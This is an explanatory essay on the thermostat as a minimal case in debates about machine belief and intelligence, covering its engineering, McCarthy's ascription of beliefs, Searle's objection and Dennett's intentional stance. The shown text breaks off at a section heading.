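# The thermostat as a minimal test case for intelligence and belief

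## What a thermostat does and what is asked of it

A thermostat keeps a temperature near a chosen value by switching a heater or a cooler on and off. It has been a standard example in the philosophy of mind and in artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1970s. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a machine this simple can have beliefs. He admitted that he did so partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. Philosophers have since used the thermostat in arguments about consciousness, and AI researchers have used it in arguments about agency and intelligence. A definition of belief or intelligence that includes thermostats may be too broad, and anyone who proposes one that excludes them has to say what they lack.

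### The device

Older household thermostats rely mainly on a bimetallic strip, which is a layer of brass bonded to a layer of steel. For every degree Celsius of warming, brass lengthens by 18 to 19 millionths of its length and steel by about 11 to 12.5 millionths, so the two layers pull against each other and the strip bends. UC Santa Barbara's *Bimetallic strip* explains that the strip is useful in thermostats because its free end moves much farther than either layer stretches.

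Manufacturers usually wind the strip into a spiral. One end is attached to a lever that the user moves to choose the set point, the temperature the thermostat should hold. The other end carries an electrical contact. As the room cools, the spiral turns until this contact touches a second one, which completes the circuit and switches on the heater. Moving the lever turns the whole spiral and changes how far the free end must travel, so the set point is represented by an angle rather than a stored number.

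Control engineers have general names for the parts of a heating system. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter whose first example is the household furnace, divides the system into sensor, controller, actuator and process. The thermostat contains the sensor and the controller. The heater is the actuator, the house is the process, and the heat that leaks out through walls and open doors is the disturbance. The sensor responds only to the air around it, so if the thermostat hangs near a roaring fire in the living room, someone in the study can still be cold.

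A switch that closed just under 20 °C and opened just over it would turn the heater on or off with every small fluctuation, which engineers call chattering. They prevent it with a dead band, a range around the set point within which the thermostat leaves the heater as it is. In some models a small magnet beside the contact provides the band, because the strip must bend some way past the set point to pull free. The disc in an electric kettle's switch gets the same effect from its shape, flipping inside out at one temperature and back only at a lower one.

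Some newer thermostats use a motion detector to learn when people are at home and adjust the set point accordingly, which Pearson counts as machine learning. The philosophical arguments are about the plain thermostat, which does not learn in this way.

### One morning in numbers

Suppose that the set point is 20 °C, and that the heater comes on below 19 °C and goes off above 21 °C. Let $T_k$ be the temperature at the latest reading, $u_k$ the state of the heater after it, and $u_{k-1}$ the state of the heater just before. The university course page *Relay Control* gives the switching rule for any set point and any width of band. With these numbers it becomes:

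$$u_k = \begin{cases} \text{on} & \text{if } T_k < 19 \\ \text{off} & \text{if } T_k > 21 \\ u_{k-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the day starts cold, and the room warms by one degree every ten minutes while the heater is on and cools by one degree every twenty minutes while it is off.

| Time | Room | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 17 °C | comes on |
| 06:30 | 20 °C | stays on |
| 06:40 | rises past 21 °C | goes off |
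| 07:00 | 20 °C | stays off |
| 07:20 | falls past 19 °C | comes on |
| 07:30 | 20 °C | stays on |

The room is at 20 °C at 06:30, 07:00 and 07:30, but the heater is on at 06:30 and 07:30 and off at 07:00. The heater's state must therefore depend on something besides the present temperature. The last line of the rule makes it depend on the heater's previous state too. Engineers call this kind of dependence on the past hysteresis.

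The thermostat's only memory is its previous state, which has two possible values and so amounts to one bit. The bit records which edge of the dead band the temperature crossed last, which is easy to mistake for a record of whether the room is warming or cooling. The engineer Dennis Bernstein, writing in IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Experts* (2007), describes a thermostat set to 70 °F whose furnace, at exactly 70, is on or off depending on whether the temperature is rising or falling. The two descriptions agree for the slow, steady sweeps he has in mind, but not when the temperature reverses within the dead band. If the sun comes through the window at 07:00 and warms a cooling room from 20 to 20.5 °C, the heater stays off, just as it would have if the room had kept cooling.

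Two thermostats with the same setting, readings and stored bit will switch identically from now on, even if one has run for ten years and the other for an hour. The rule needs an initial value for that bit, because a device that starts up inside the band has no previous state to repeat. The program in *Relay Control* starts with the heater off.

AI researchers would call the thermostat's rule a policy, which is a rule that gives a system's next action, or the probability of each action, from what it has observed so far. A chess program also has a policy, but the thermostat's is simple enough to write in three lines.

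### Timers and light switches

Once conditions steady in the morning, the heater runs for twenty minutes in every hour. A timer could do the same, so as long as the weather held, an observer who watched only the heater could not tell whether a thermostat or a timer was controlling it.

A timer and a thermostat behave differently when someone opens a window. The timer keeps to its schedule because it receives no information about the room. This is open-loop control, in which the controller does not use any measurement of what it controls. The thermostat uses closed-loop control, in which the heater warms the room, the room warms the bimetallic strip, and the strip switches the heater off. The feedback is negative, meaning that a measured departure from the target triggers an action that reduces it.

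Pearson calculates how much such a loop improves a car's cruise control. A fixed throttle that holds 65 miles an hour on a flat road lets the car slow to 60 on a 1 per cent slope. A controller that reads the speedometer and opens the throttle in proportion to the shortfall cuts the effect of the slope by a factor of 101, to about a twentieth of a mile an hour. But the car then runs a little slow everywhere, at about 64.4 miles an hour even on a flat road.

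A light switch, like a thermostat, holds one bit, since it stays where someone left it. In *The Conscious Mind*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses his own light switch to explain what a physical bit is. The lever can rest at any number of heights, but only two classes of position make a difference to the lamp. The switch differs from a thermostat because it has no sensor and no target. A thermostat acts on the gap between its target and a measurement.

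### Four questions

People who argue about thermostats are often answering different questions: whether a thermostat believes anything, experiences anything, has a goal, or is intelligent. McCarthy advised considering mental qualities one at a time, because the machines of his day had few of them and not all had the same ones. His advice is useful here because answering yes to one of the four questions does not imply a yes to the others.

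Beliefs have what philosophers call intentionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, or to stand for them. The word has no special connection with intending. A belief that the room is cold is about the room, but a stone's coldness isn't about anything. Much of the dispute over thermostats and belief concerns whether the bend in the strip is about the room or is merely an effect of it.

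Someone can accept that a system has beliefs and still deny that it has experiences. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), most theories of belief and desire imply no necessary connection between either and consciousness. On some of those theories, a simple program that learns from rewards would have beliefs if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals.

In this debate, experience means consciousness in the sense that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made standard in 1974: a system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from sentience, which is experience that feels good or bad, and from abilities such as navigation, which a system could in principle have without experience. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) suggests an example of the reverse, experience with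 hardly any ability, in a "locked-in" brain organoid, a clump of laboratory-grown brain tissue that cannot act on the world. Nobody knows whether such tissue is conscious, but the idea is coherent, which is enough to show that experience and intelligence are different concepts.

The question about goals looks like the easiest of the four, because the set point is visible on the dial. An influential paper of 1943 treated purpose as, roughly, the correction of error. But having a goal in this thin sense implies little about agency or intelligence. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) accepts that the set point is a "minimal mandate" but does not class the thermostat as an agent, because the device compares two temperatures and has no means of judging how much the difference matters. The float valve in a toilet cistern returns the water to the same level after every flush, so it also has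 a goal if holding a target is enough, but nobody thinks it is intelligent.

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a small program that would solve calculus problems better than most people, though few would call it conscious. The program is a narrow AI system, meaning one built or trained for a single kind of task, like a chess engine or an image classifier. McCarthy described the AI programs of 1979 as similarly narrow. They played particular games, proved theorems in a particular logic, or handled sentences about one subject.

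These cases show that the concepts are distinct, but the properties may still be related in the world. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, hold that consciousness and intelligence are independent in principle. They also find that the features that would indicate consciousness, according to theories of it, overlap closely with those needed for general intelligence. So on some theories, evidence for one could also be evidence for the other, even though neither entails the other.

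### Why so small a case

People who argue about whether a dog or a large language model has beliefs are partly arguing about facts, because nobody fully understands what goes on inside either. Engineers know exactly how a thermostat works. Two people can agree on how fast brass expands, how wide the dead band is and where the contact stood at every minute of the morning, and still disagree about whether the thermostat believed the room was cold. They disagree about what it takes to believe something. Disagreements about whether it has goals or intelligence are likewise about what it takes to have them.

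Experience may be an exception. Chalmers argues that a complete account of a system's processing would leave open whether the system has any experience, and that this is true of both brains and thermostats. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* he adds that a more complex model would not help, since it would explain more abilities but not experience. If he is right, two people who know every fact about the strip and the switch could still disagree about a further fact, whether the thermostat has experience, and clearer definitions would not settle the disagreement.

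This affects how far the thermostat can be used to test theories. Chandaria and colleagues test their method for estimating whether a system is conscious on a human and a thermostat, two cases where the right answer is supposed to be obvious, but Chalmers does not accept that it is obvious for the thermostat. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) similarly rejects purely behavioural definitions of agency, partly because most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent. This argument depends on that intuition, so someone who doesn't share it can keep a behavioural definition and accept that the thermostat is an agent.

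McCarthy said he chose the thermostat as an example because people can understand it perfectly well without the concept of belief. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) compared it to the number one. People who only dealt with single objects wouldn't bother with numbers, but a theory of number would be worse if it left out one or zero. In his comparison, a stone is the zero. He did not think complexity mattered most. A car is more complicated than a thermostat, but he found it hard to ascribe any beliefs or goals to a car.

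## McCarthy's claim that a thermostat has beliefs, and Searle's reply

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy mainly asked when people are right to say that a machine believes something, and what they gain by saying it. He treated these as separate questions.

### When to say that a machine believes something

McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand how the machine is built, explain or predict what it does, or repair or improve it. He allowed that ascribing beliefs may never be logically required, even for people. But there may be no other brief way to state what someone knows about a machine's condition.

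Information, in his sense, picks out one possibility from several. "The thermostat believes the room is too cold" carries information because the thermostat could have been in another state. On the morning described earlier, the sentence applies to the thermostat at 06:00, when the room is cold, but not at 06:40.

Usefulness is harder to show, because anyone with a program's complete listing can in principle work out everything it will do without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy gave several reasons for mentioning them anyway. People can seldom see what state a running program is in. A simulation of it might run a billion times too slowly, and no finite number of simulations would prove a general claim about its behaviour. A set of beliefs and goals is easier to understand than a listing and is probably close to what the designer had in mind, so someone debugging the program can first work out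 which belief is false and then look for the code that produced it.

McCarthy's example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. When a user's program won't start, it may be because the system believes that the user doesn't want to run it, has just had a turn, or has used up his quota. A repairer can often test these guesses while knowing little about how the system works.

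McCarthy accepted that hardly any of this applies to the thermostat. He thought that ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure people know very incompletely.

### Judging a whole set of beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had given similar reasons in 1971 for what he called the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. McCarthy's paper differs in giving criteria for ascribing particular beliefs to particular machines.

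Someone who knows how a machine works can write down a rule for its beliefs, which McCarthy called $B(s,p)$. $B(s,p)$ is true when the machine, in state $s$, believes the sentence $p$. This definition is structural because it refers to the machine's state and not to its behaviour. McCarthy distrusted behavioural definitions because one mental state can stop another from showing. For example, politeness may stop a person from saying that they think you are thick-headed.

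A belief predicate of this kind is ad hoc, because each machine needs a new one. A general definition would be a single predicate $B(W,M,s,p)$ that determined whether any machine $M$ in state $s$ and world $W$ believed $p$. McCarthy wrote that he did not see how to give such a definition and thought it was impossible. He had no proof, but his comments on the philosopher Donald Davidson suggest a reason. Engineers can build the same information-processing system out of relays, electronic gates or, in principle, neurons, so physics alone does not determine what information a system processes. One thermostat registers cold as the angle of a metal spiral and another as a number in a chip, and it is hard to think of a shared physical property that could appear in a general formula.

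His way round the problem was a second-order definition, which judges belief predicates instead of individual beliefs. He wrote it as $\beta(W,M,B)$, meaning that $B$ is a good account of what machine $M$ believes in world $W$. "Good" means that $B$ ascribes the beliefs that people would expect $M$ to have. The beliefs themselves can be false. More than one predicate might be good, so McCarthy counted a machine as believing a sentence only if all the good ones agree on it:

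$$M \text{ believes } p \text{ in state } s \iff \forall B\,\big(\beta(W,M,B) \rightarrow B(s,p)\big)$$

The formula works only if at least one good predicate exists. If there were none, the right-hand side would be true of every sentence, and the formula would imply that the machine believes everything. McCarthy conceded that a second-order definition cannot guarantee that a good predicate exists, or that there is only one.

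McCarthy expected serious rivals to a given ascription of beliefs to be rare, and compared the situation to breaking a code. A codebreaker guesses at cipher systems until one turns the text into a plausible message. Nobody proves that the solution is unique, but a second one almost never turns up unless the text is very short.

That exception is a problem for McCarthy's example because a thermostat has so few states that, like a very short text, it could fit many different interpretations. McCarthy offered two. The simpler one ascribes three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. The other ascribes a belief about what the temperature is and a belief about what it should be. He said it was not clear which was better, though he would use the more complex one to allow for errors in the thermometer. These two interpretations cause little trouble for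 his definition. A thermostat that believes the room is at 17 °C and should be at 20 °C believes something that obviously implies the room is too cold, so both predicates can count that as a belief. Other rival interpretations are harder to reconcile with the definition.

### The criteria applied to a thermostat

McCarthy's thermostat has a dead band of one degree on either side of the set point. He gave it one goal, "The room should be OK". Searle later asked him in person what his thermostat believed. In Searle's account, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), McCarthy listed the same three beliefs. For a set point of 20 °C, these beliefs match the thermostat's states as follows.

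| Room | Heater contact | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Below 19 °C | closed | "The room is too cold" |
| 19 to 21 °C, last outside this range when cold | closed | "The room is OK" |
| 19 to 21 °C, last outside this range when hot | open | "The room is OK" |
| Above 21 °C | open | "The room is too hot" |

McCarthy ascribed no other beliefs to the thermostat. In his account, it has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on.

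McCarthy listed seven deliberately loose criteria for a good belief predicate and checked the thermostat against them in one short paragraph. A closer check reveals several gaps.

McCarthy wanted a machine's beliefs to be as consistent as possible. The thermostat's beliefs are consistent because it never has more than one at a time. McCarthy said they are consistent because they are independent of one another, which is wrong, since "too cold" and "too hot" contradict each other. He also wanted a set of beliefs to include the obvious consequences of its members. "The room is too cold" obviously implies "The room is not too hot", which his predicate leaves out. McCarthy noted only that the thermostat does no reasoning. Someone could add the missing sentences, but that would make the predicate less simple.

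Beliefs should also change sensibly. New beliefs should follow from old ones or come from messages or observations, and beliefs should not change too quickly. The thermostat does well by this standard, because its beliefs come from observing the temperature and the dead band keeps them steady. Without a dead band, a thermostat near its set point might switch several times a minute between believing the room is too cold and believing it is too hot.

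The criterion about goals connects beliefs with action. McCarthy treated beliefs of the form "It would be good if ..." as goals, and then asked whether the machine does what it believes will achieve them. In his 1983 article, he called this the principle of rationality and said that AI researchers could use it to understand much behaviour. But when he applied it to the thermostat in 1979, he found only that the thermostat's beliefs lead to actions that suit its goal, which is a weaker condition. To do what it believes will make the room OK, a thermostat would need a belief about what the furnace does, and McCarthy did not ascribe one to it.

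Someone could add a fourth belief, that the furnace warms the room. But a rival set of beliefs would explain the same switching. Suppose that when the room is cold, the thermostat believes that the room is too hot and that the furnace cools it. It would then have a good reason to turn on the furnace. This rival ascribes no more beliefs than the repaired version of McCarthy's predicate does. The requirement that beliefs about the surroundings come from observation counts against the rival, since a state that was always the opposite of the truth would hardly be an observation of the room.

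McCarthy also preferred to treat changes inside a machine as changes in its beliefs, as far as this is reasonable. The table contains a change that his predicate doesn't capture, because at 20 °C the contact may be open or closed but the thermostat's belief is the same either way. A belief that the heat is on would distinguish the two cases, but McCarthy expressly denied that the thermostat has this belief. He may have pictured a thermostat that sends a message only when the room is too cold or too hot, and a furnace that stores the last message. The bit that distinguishes the two cases would then be stored in the furnace.

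If two predicates explain the same behaviour and internal changes, McCarthy preferred the one that ascribes fewer beliefs. That is, he preferred $B_1$ to $B_2$ if $B_2$ ascribes every belief that $B_1$ does and at least one more. A stone neither changes nor behaves, so by this criterion it has no beliefs. A thermostat does change and act, so a predicate that gave it no beliefs would leave something unexplained. But the criterion only compares sets of beliefs with each other, not with the switching rule, which explains everything the thermostat does, including the extra bit, without mentioning belief.

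Another criterion is that a machine's assertions should be among its beliefs unless it is lying. McCarthy set this aside because the thermostat sends only commands. A few lines earlier, though, he had described the thermostat as sending the furnace a message that the room is too cold. When the message is a closed electrical contact, there may be no difference between reporting that the room is cold and ordering heat.

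McCarthy found one real advantage in ascribing beliefs to thermostats. He preferred predicates that fit a whole family of machines, and the three beliefs fit thermostats that measure and represent temperature in quite different ways. Apart from this, he thought the benefit was "modest".

### What the thermostat does not believe

The remaining criterion allows for beliefs about one's own beliefs, such as a program's belief that it does not know how to get to Boston. The thermostat may believe that the room is too hot, but it has no beliefs about its beliefs. McCarthy thought that most machines of his day also lacked them, but that programs would need them to reason about what they did not know and where to find it.

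McCarthy also denied that the thermostat understands the concept of "too cold". The parts of the sentence "The room is too cold" belong to our language, and nothing in the thermostat corresponds to them one by one. His belief predicate pairs a whole state with a whole sentence, in whatever language the speaker finds convenient, and he did not assume that the machine stores sentences. He could therefore discuss the beliefs of dogs and corporations without supposing that they think in English. In the 1983 article, he gave the example of someone who says that a dog wants to go out, without claiming that the dog can form the thought "I want to go out" or that it knows it is a dog.

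The comparison with dogs makes the thermostat seem more capable than it is. A person who believes that the room is too cold can also believe that the soup is too cold or that the room is too dark, because she can recombine the concepts. A dog can perhaps do something similar with its dinner and its walk. A thermostat's three beliefs have nothing in common except the goal they serve.

These criteria help to explain why McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs to a car, despite its complexity. He added that the same may be true of a computer's basic hardware, considered apart from the program it is running. In both cases, it is difficult to find a goal that the machine pursues by itself, or a state that represents the world as being a certain way.

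### A stuck valve and a cut wire

McCarthy's house had a thermostat upstairs and another downstairs, each controlling the flow of hot water to its floor. A third thermostat kept the central hot water at the right temperature by turning the furnace on and off. One day it was too hot upstairs. McCarthy asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to turn off the water but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

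In the story, belief words help a repairer diagnose a fault. If the thermostat "believes something false," he checks the sensor, and if it "tried and couldn't," he checks the valve. But a plumber who had never thought of thermostats as having beliefs would have checked the same parts, because "the sensor reads low" and "the valve is stuck" distinguish the possibilities equally well. The only advantage of the belief words is that he doesn't need to know what kind of sensor it is to use them.

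McCarthy was careful to limit what he ascribed to the system. It couldn't turn off the hot water, but it did not know this and had no way to report the failure. The family dealt with the problem by shutting everything down until the whole house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The system was physically able to do the same, but it had neither the knowledge nor the will. He suggested that a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded.

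The 1983 article describes such a system, for which the case for belief words is stronger. McCarthy imagined a climate controller that knows each family member's preferences, detects who is in the room, and finds a compromise when several people are present. Its social ranking depends on how loudly people talk. A technical appendix explains this, but hardly anyone reads it. Someone who is uncomfortable might guess that the controller regards Grandpa as more important and is keeping the room hot in case he comes in, that it has confused her with Grandpa, or that it has forgotten what she likes. A child could ask for a change by having someone tell it that Grandpa isn't here. People would need to study the system closely to state these guesses in terms of sensors and stored variables.

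McCarthy found a real example in the instructions for an electric blanket. The manufacturer warned that a control left on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot and make the bed too cold. McCarthy thought the manufacturer could have dropped the quotation marks. He conceded that the example was extreme, since most people can understand such a control without the word, but he thought the wording would help some people. He considered it silly, however, to say "This terminal hates me!" and hit the terminal, because the words convey nothing useful about it.

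In the 1979 paper, McCarthy also considered a thermostat with its wires to the furnace cut. He wanted to say that it still knows whether the room is too cold, because this would help someone repair it. The case is awkward for his own criteria because the thermostat no longer affects the room, so its beliefs have no successful action to explain. He answered that we are entitled to distinguish a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts. On that description, the thermostat keeps its beliefs because it is still a temperature control system, even though it is failing to control the temperature.

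### Searle's objection

Searle (1980) brought up the thermostat in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* as part of a larger argument. He imagined sitting in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching one string of symbols with another. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he is doing just what a computer does, he concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

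Some researchers at Berkeley replied that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also objected that if taking something in, processing it and putting something out is enough for understanding, then perhaps a stomach understands, since at some level of description it processes information too. He cited McCarthy's sentence about thermostats as evidence that AI researchers were willing to accept conclusions like this.

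His target was what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. The part of his argument that concerns thermostats has four premises:

1. A science of the mind must be able to distinguish systems that have minds from systems that don't.
2. The difference must lie in the systems themselves. If it were in the eye of the beholder, anyone could decide that hurricanes have minds and people don't.
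3. People have beliefs, while thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not.
4. According to McCarthy, a thermostat has beliefs in exactly the same sense that people do, and so do most of the other machines in the room.

Searle concluded that McCarthy's view is false, because it contradicts a fact that any theory of the mind has to start from. He also concluded that if the view were true, it would ruin strong AI as a science of the mind. The mind would be everywhere, so strong AI couldn't explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, which is what we wanted to know.

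Searle asserted "without argument" that thermostats lack beliefs, because arguing against McCarthy was not the aim of his article. But he did invite readers to think for a minute about what it would take to establish that the "hunk of metal on the wall" had real beliefs. They would need propositional content, which is what is believed to be so, and conditions of satisfaction, which are the circumstances that would make the belief true. They would also need a direction of fit, meaning that a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to match a desire. Real beliefs can also be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious. Searle concluded that the thermostat is not a candidate for having such beliefs.

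Some features on this list matter more to belief than others. McCarthy's predicate at least assigns the thermostat a content and a condition under which it is true, and the device responds differently to the temperature of the room and the position of the dial. The dispute is over whether that content really belongs to the thermostat. The thermostat plainly lacks the emotional and intellectual varieties of belief, but believing may not require them. Searle himself found it natural to ascribe mental states to dogs, and it isn't obvious that a dog can hold a belief dogmatically. McCarthy had said in advance that he would not try to answer anyone who held that a machine must do something further before it can have mental qualities. That refusal is reasonable if the further requirement is anxiety or superstition, but not if it is content, because every belief must have content.

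Searle also explained why people talk as if machines had beliefs. We say that a photoelectric cell lets a door "know" when to open. He thought we find it natural to extend our own intentionality to tools because they are extensions of our purposes, so we speak as though their states were about things in the way our thoughts are. He regarded such talk as metaphor and thought we could conclude nothing about the door from it.

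### McCarthy's answer

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, published in the same issue of the journal, McCarthy (1980) replied that Searle had misunderstood him. He had never held that all machinery believes, and he did not mean to include telephones, light switches or calculators. He thought it useful to ascribe beliefs to a system only when someone's knowledge about it is best expressed that way, and the beliefs must satisfy axioms like those in his 1979 paper. He wrote that thermostats are "sometimes such systems", for example when one tells a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it. He also made the comparison with 0 and 1 in the number system, which he used again in 1983.

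McCarthy was right about the wording. The sentence Searle quoted from him ascribes beliefs to most machines "capable of problem solving performance", while Searle's version ascribes them to most of the machines in the room, including the tape recorder and the light switch. McCarthy's theory does not imply that minds are everywhere, since it ascribes no beliefs to stones and leaves open whether cars have any.

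McCarthy's seven criteria don't clearly rule out the light switch. When the switch is up, one could ascribe to it the belief that someone wants light and the goal of giving people what they want. That belief would be consistent, would change only when someone moved the lever, and would lead to a suitable action. The switch fails because ascribing a belief to it adds nothing useful to the statement that it is up.

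How useful it is to say that a thermostat has beliefs depends on who is speaking and who is listening. It may be the best way to explain a thermostat to a child and a poor way to explain it to a heating engineer, but whether the thermostat has a belief can hardly depend on which of them is listening. Searle has no reason to disagree if McCarthy meant only that such talk is sometimes helpful, since Searle also thought it natural. To claim that the thermostat really has beliefs, McCarthy needed the other half of his 1979 account, the test of whether an ascription is legitimate, which does not depend on the listener.

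McCarthy's test is demanding because it requires the ascription to express the same information about a thermostat as about a person. If we hear that a woman believes her room is too cold, we learn that she may put on a jumper, complain to the landlord, say "yes" if anyone asks whether she is cold, and remember it tomorrow. We learn only that the heater is about to come on when we hear the same about a thermostat, so just a small part of the information is shared. McCarthy could reply that belief comes in larger and smaller amounts, as his comparison with numbers suggests, and that the shared part is a minimal belief. This position is coherent, but it gives up the claim that Searle attacked, that a thermostat believes in exactly the same sense as our spouses and children do.

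The comparison with numbers has a further weakness. Mathematicians count 0 and 1 as numbers because doing so simplifies arithmetic, and nobody can object that 0 is not really a number, since it does everything arithmetic requires of one. Searle would say that even if including thermostats simplified a theory of belief, that would not show that a piece of metal has a mental state.

### Whose beliefs they are

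In his rejoinder in the same issue, Searle distinguished two kinds of statement. When he says that he is hungry, he describes a state that he is actually in. He called this intrinsic intentionality. When he says that the German sentence "Es regnet" means that it is raining, he means that people use it to say so, not that the sentence has a mental state. He called this an observer-relative ascription, because its truth depends entirely on the mental states of the people who use the sentence. He thought McCarthy had confused the two, since we speak of a thermostat's beliefs because we designed it to serve our purposes, and it has no mental life of its own.

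Searle also defended his starting point that thermostats lack beliefs. A commentator named Marshall had suggested that science might overturn this claim, just as it overturned the claim that tables are solid. Searle answered that physicists had discovered something new about tables, while everyone already knows the relevant facts about thermostats. To establish that thermostats have beliefs as we do, someone would have to discover, for example, that by some miracle they have nervous systems that can support mental states.

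This answer weakens the claim it was meant to protect. Searle wanted to treat it as a plain empirical fact that thermostats lack beliefs, but McCarthy knew every fact about thermostats that Searle knew and still disagreed. Searle's "datum" is therefore a judgement about which facts are enough for belief. Almost everyone shares that judgement, and anyone whose theory conflicts with it owes some explanation. But Searle can't use it to refute McCarthy, because McCarthy denied it.

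The requirement that minds differ from other things in themselves, and not merely in how people describe them, is easier to defend. McCarthy's appeal to useful description does not meet it, and Searle's own account does not fully meet it either. He held that intrinsic intentionality comes from the causal powers of brains, or of anything with equivalent powers, but he admitted that nobody knew how brains produce it. His account implies that people have intrinsic intentionality, since they have brains. It provides no test for an unfamiliar machine, beyond the claim that running a program is not sufficient.

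Donald Walter, a commentator from the Brain Research Institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, complained that Searle kept asserting this alternative without describing it. Searle had called it absurd to suppose that a man and some water pipes could together understand Chinese when neither does so alone. Walter adapted that sentence to heating, observing that neither a bimetallic strip nor a furnace keeps a room's temperature within limits by itself, but the two together do. Searle dismissed this as a weak analogy. It does show that a whole can do what none of its parts can do, which is enough to defeat any argument that moves directly from the parts to the whole. It does not answer the version of Searle's argument in which the man memorises the rules and becomes the whole system. The cases also differ because anyone can check a room's temperature with a thermometer, but the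 two sides disagreed about what would count as checking for understanding.

The idea that we lend thermostats our own intentionality explains a thermostat's purpose better than its connection to the room. A sentence depends completely on its users, so "Es regnet" would be a row of marks if everyone who knew German died. A thermostat would go on switching the heater as the room cooled and warmed even if everyone left the house, and its state would still depend on the temperature. People create that connection when they install the device, but it does not depend on them afterwards. They also supply the device's purpose, and with it the standard by which 17 °C is too cold.

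McCarthy comes closest to Searle when he discusses a thermostat whose wires have been cut. The strip still bends as the room cools, but the bending has no effect. McCarthy still wanted to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, and he justified this by saying that we may classify it, in our language, as a broken control system. That justification depends on how people classify the device, as Searle had said all such ascriptions do.

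## Dennett's test of belief by predictive success

Searle objected that a thermostat's beliefs depend on how people choose to describe it. Dennett agreed that people choose their descriptions, but pointed out that this choice does not determine whether the descriptions work. Anyone can treat a machine as a believer, predict its behaviour on that basis, and check whether the predictions come true. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) made this predictive success the whole test of belief, developing an idea from *Intentional Systems* (1971).

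### Three ways to predict a thermostat

Dennett used the word "stance" for a strategy for predicting a thing's behavior. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from what the thing is made of, what acts on it and the laws of physics, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will do what its makers intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and they expect it to act on those beliefs and desires.

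At 06:00 on the morning described earlier, the room is at 17 °C and the thermostat is set to 20 °C. A physicist could calculate how far the spiral has turned at that temperature and whether the contacts touch. Someone who had read the maker's leaflet would know that the heater comes on below 19 °C. Someone who took the intentional stance would reason that the thermostat wants the room near 20 °C, can tell that it is colder, and knows that the heater will help. All three would predict that the heater comes on.

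At 06:39 the predictions differ. The heater is on and the room is just below 21 °C, the top of the dead band. A rational agent that wanted to keep the room between 19 and 21 °C, and knew what heaters do, would turn the heater off now. The thermostat leaves the heater on until the room has passed 21 °C. The intentional prediction is correct if we add that the thermostat doesn't look ahead, but we know that only from its design. If its contacts have corroded, we can't predict its behavior from its design or its supposed wishes, and we have to use physics instead. Dennett made the same point about an alarm clock full of liquid helium.

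The intentional stance is most useful when the physical and design stances take too much work. A chess position usually allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. Someone who asks what a sensible player would do can rule out most of a chess computer's moves without knowing anything about its program. A thermostat can only turn the heat on or off, and its design is easy to learn, so the intentional stance saves little work in predicting what it will do.

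### Why the lectern fails

Dennett holds that a believer is any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. On his account, a system believes a particular thing just when that belief appears in the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour. He did not try to separate real believers from things that are merely convenient to treat as believers. He applied this stance to clams, to apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come, and to thermostats, which turn off the boiler when they come to believe that the room is warm enough.

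A definition this broad might include everything. Dennett tested it on the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

Dennett did not count the lectern as a believer because treating it as one predicts nothing we didn't already know. We already expected it to stay where it was, and we chose its belief and desire to fit that expectation. A thermostat's supposed beliefs are more useful because they change with the room. Someone who has never looked inside a thermostat can use them to predict that opening a window in January will turn on the heater.

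It is less clear that a thermostat's behaviour is voluminously predictable. It may switch the heater thousands of times in a winter, but it only ever turns it on or off, and Dennett did not say how much variety a believer needs. People behave in far more varied ways but are less reliable. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands back two cents too little. Stich first supposes that the boy is bad at sums, rather than that he believes quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. We could not explain the mistake as bad arithmetic if we could ascribe only the beliefs that a rational agent ought to have. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards where necessary. A thermostat requires little revision because it does no sums. It is easier to predict than the boy, although he is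 obviously the better candidate for having beliefs, so reliable prediction of a narrow range of behaviour is poor evidence of belief.

### What householders predict

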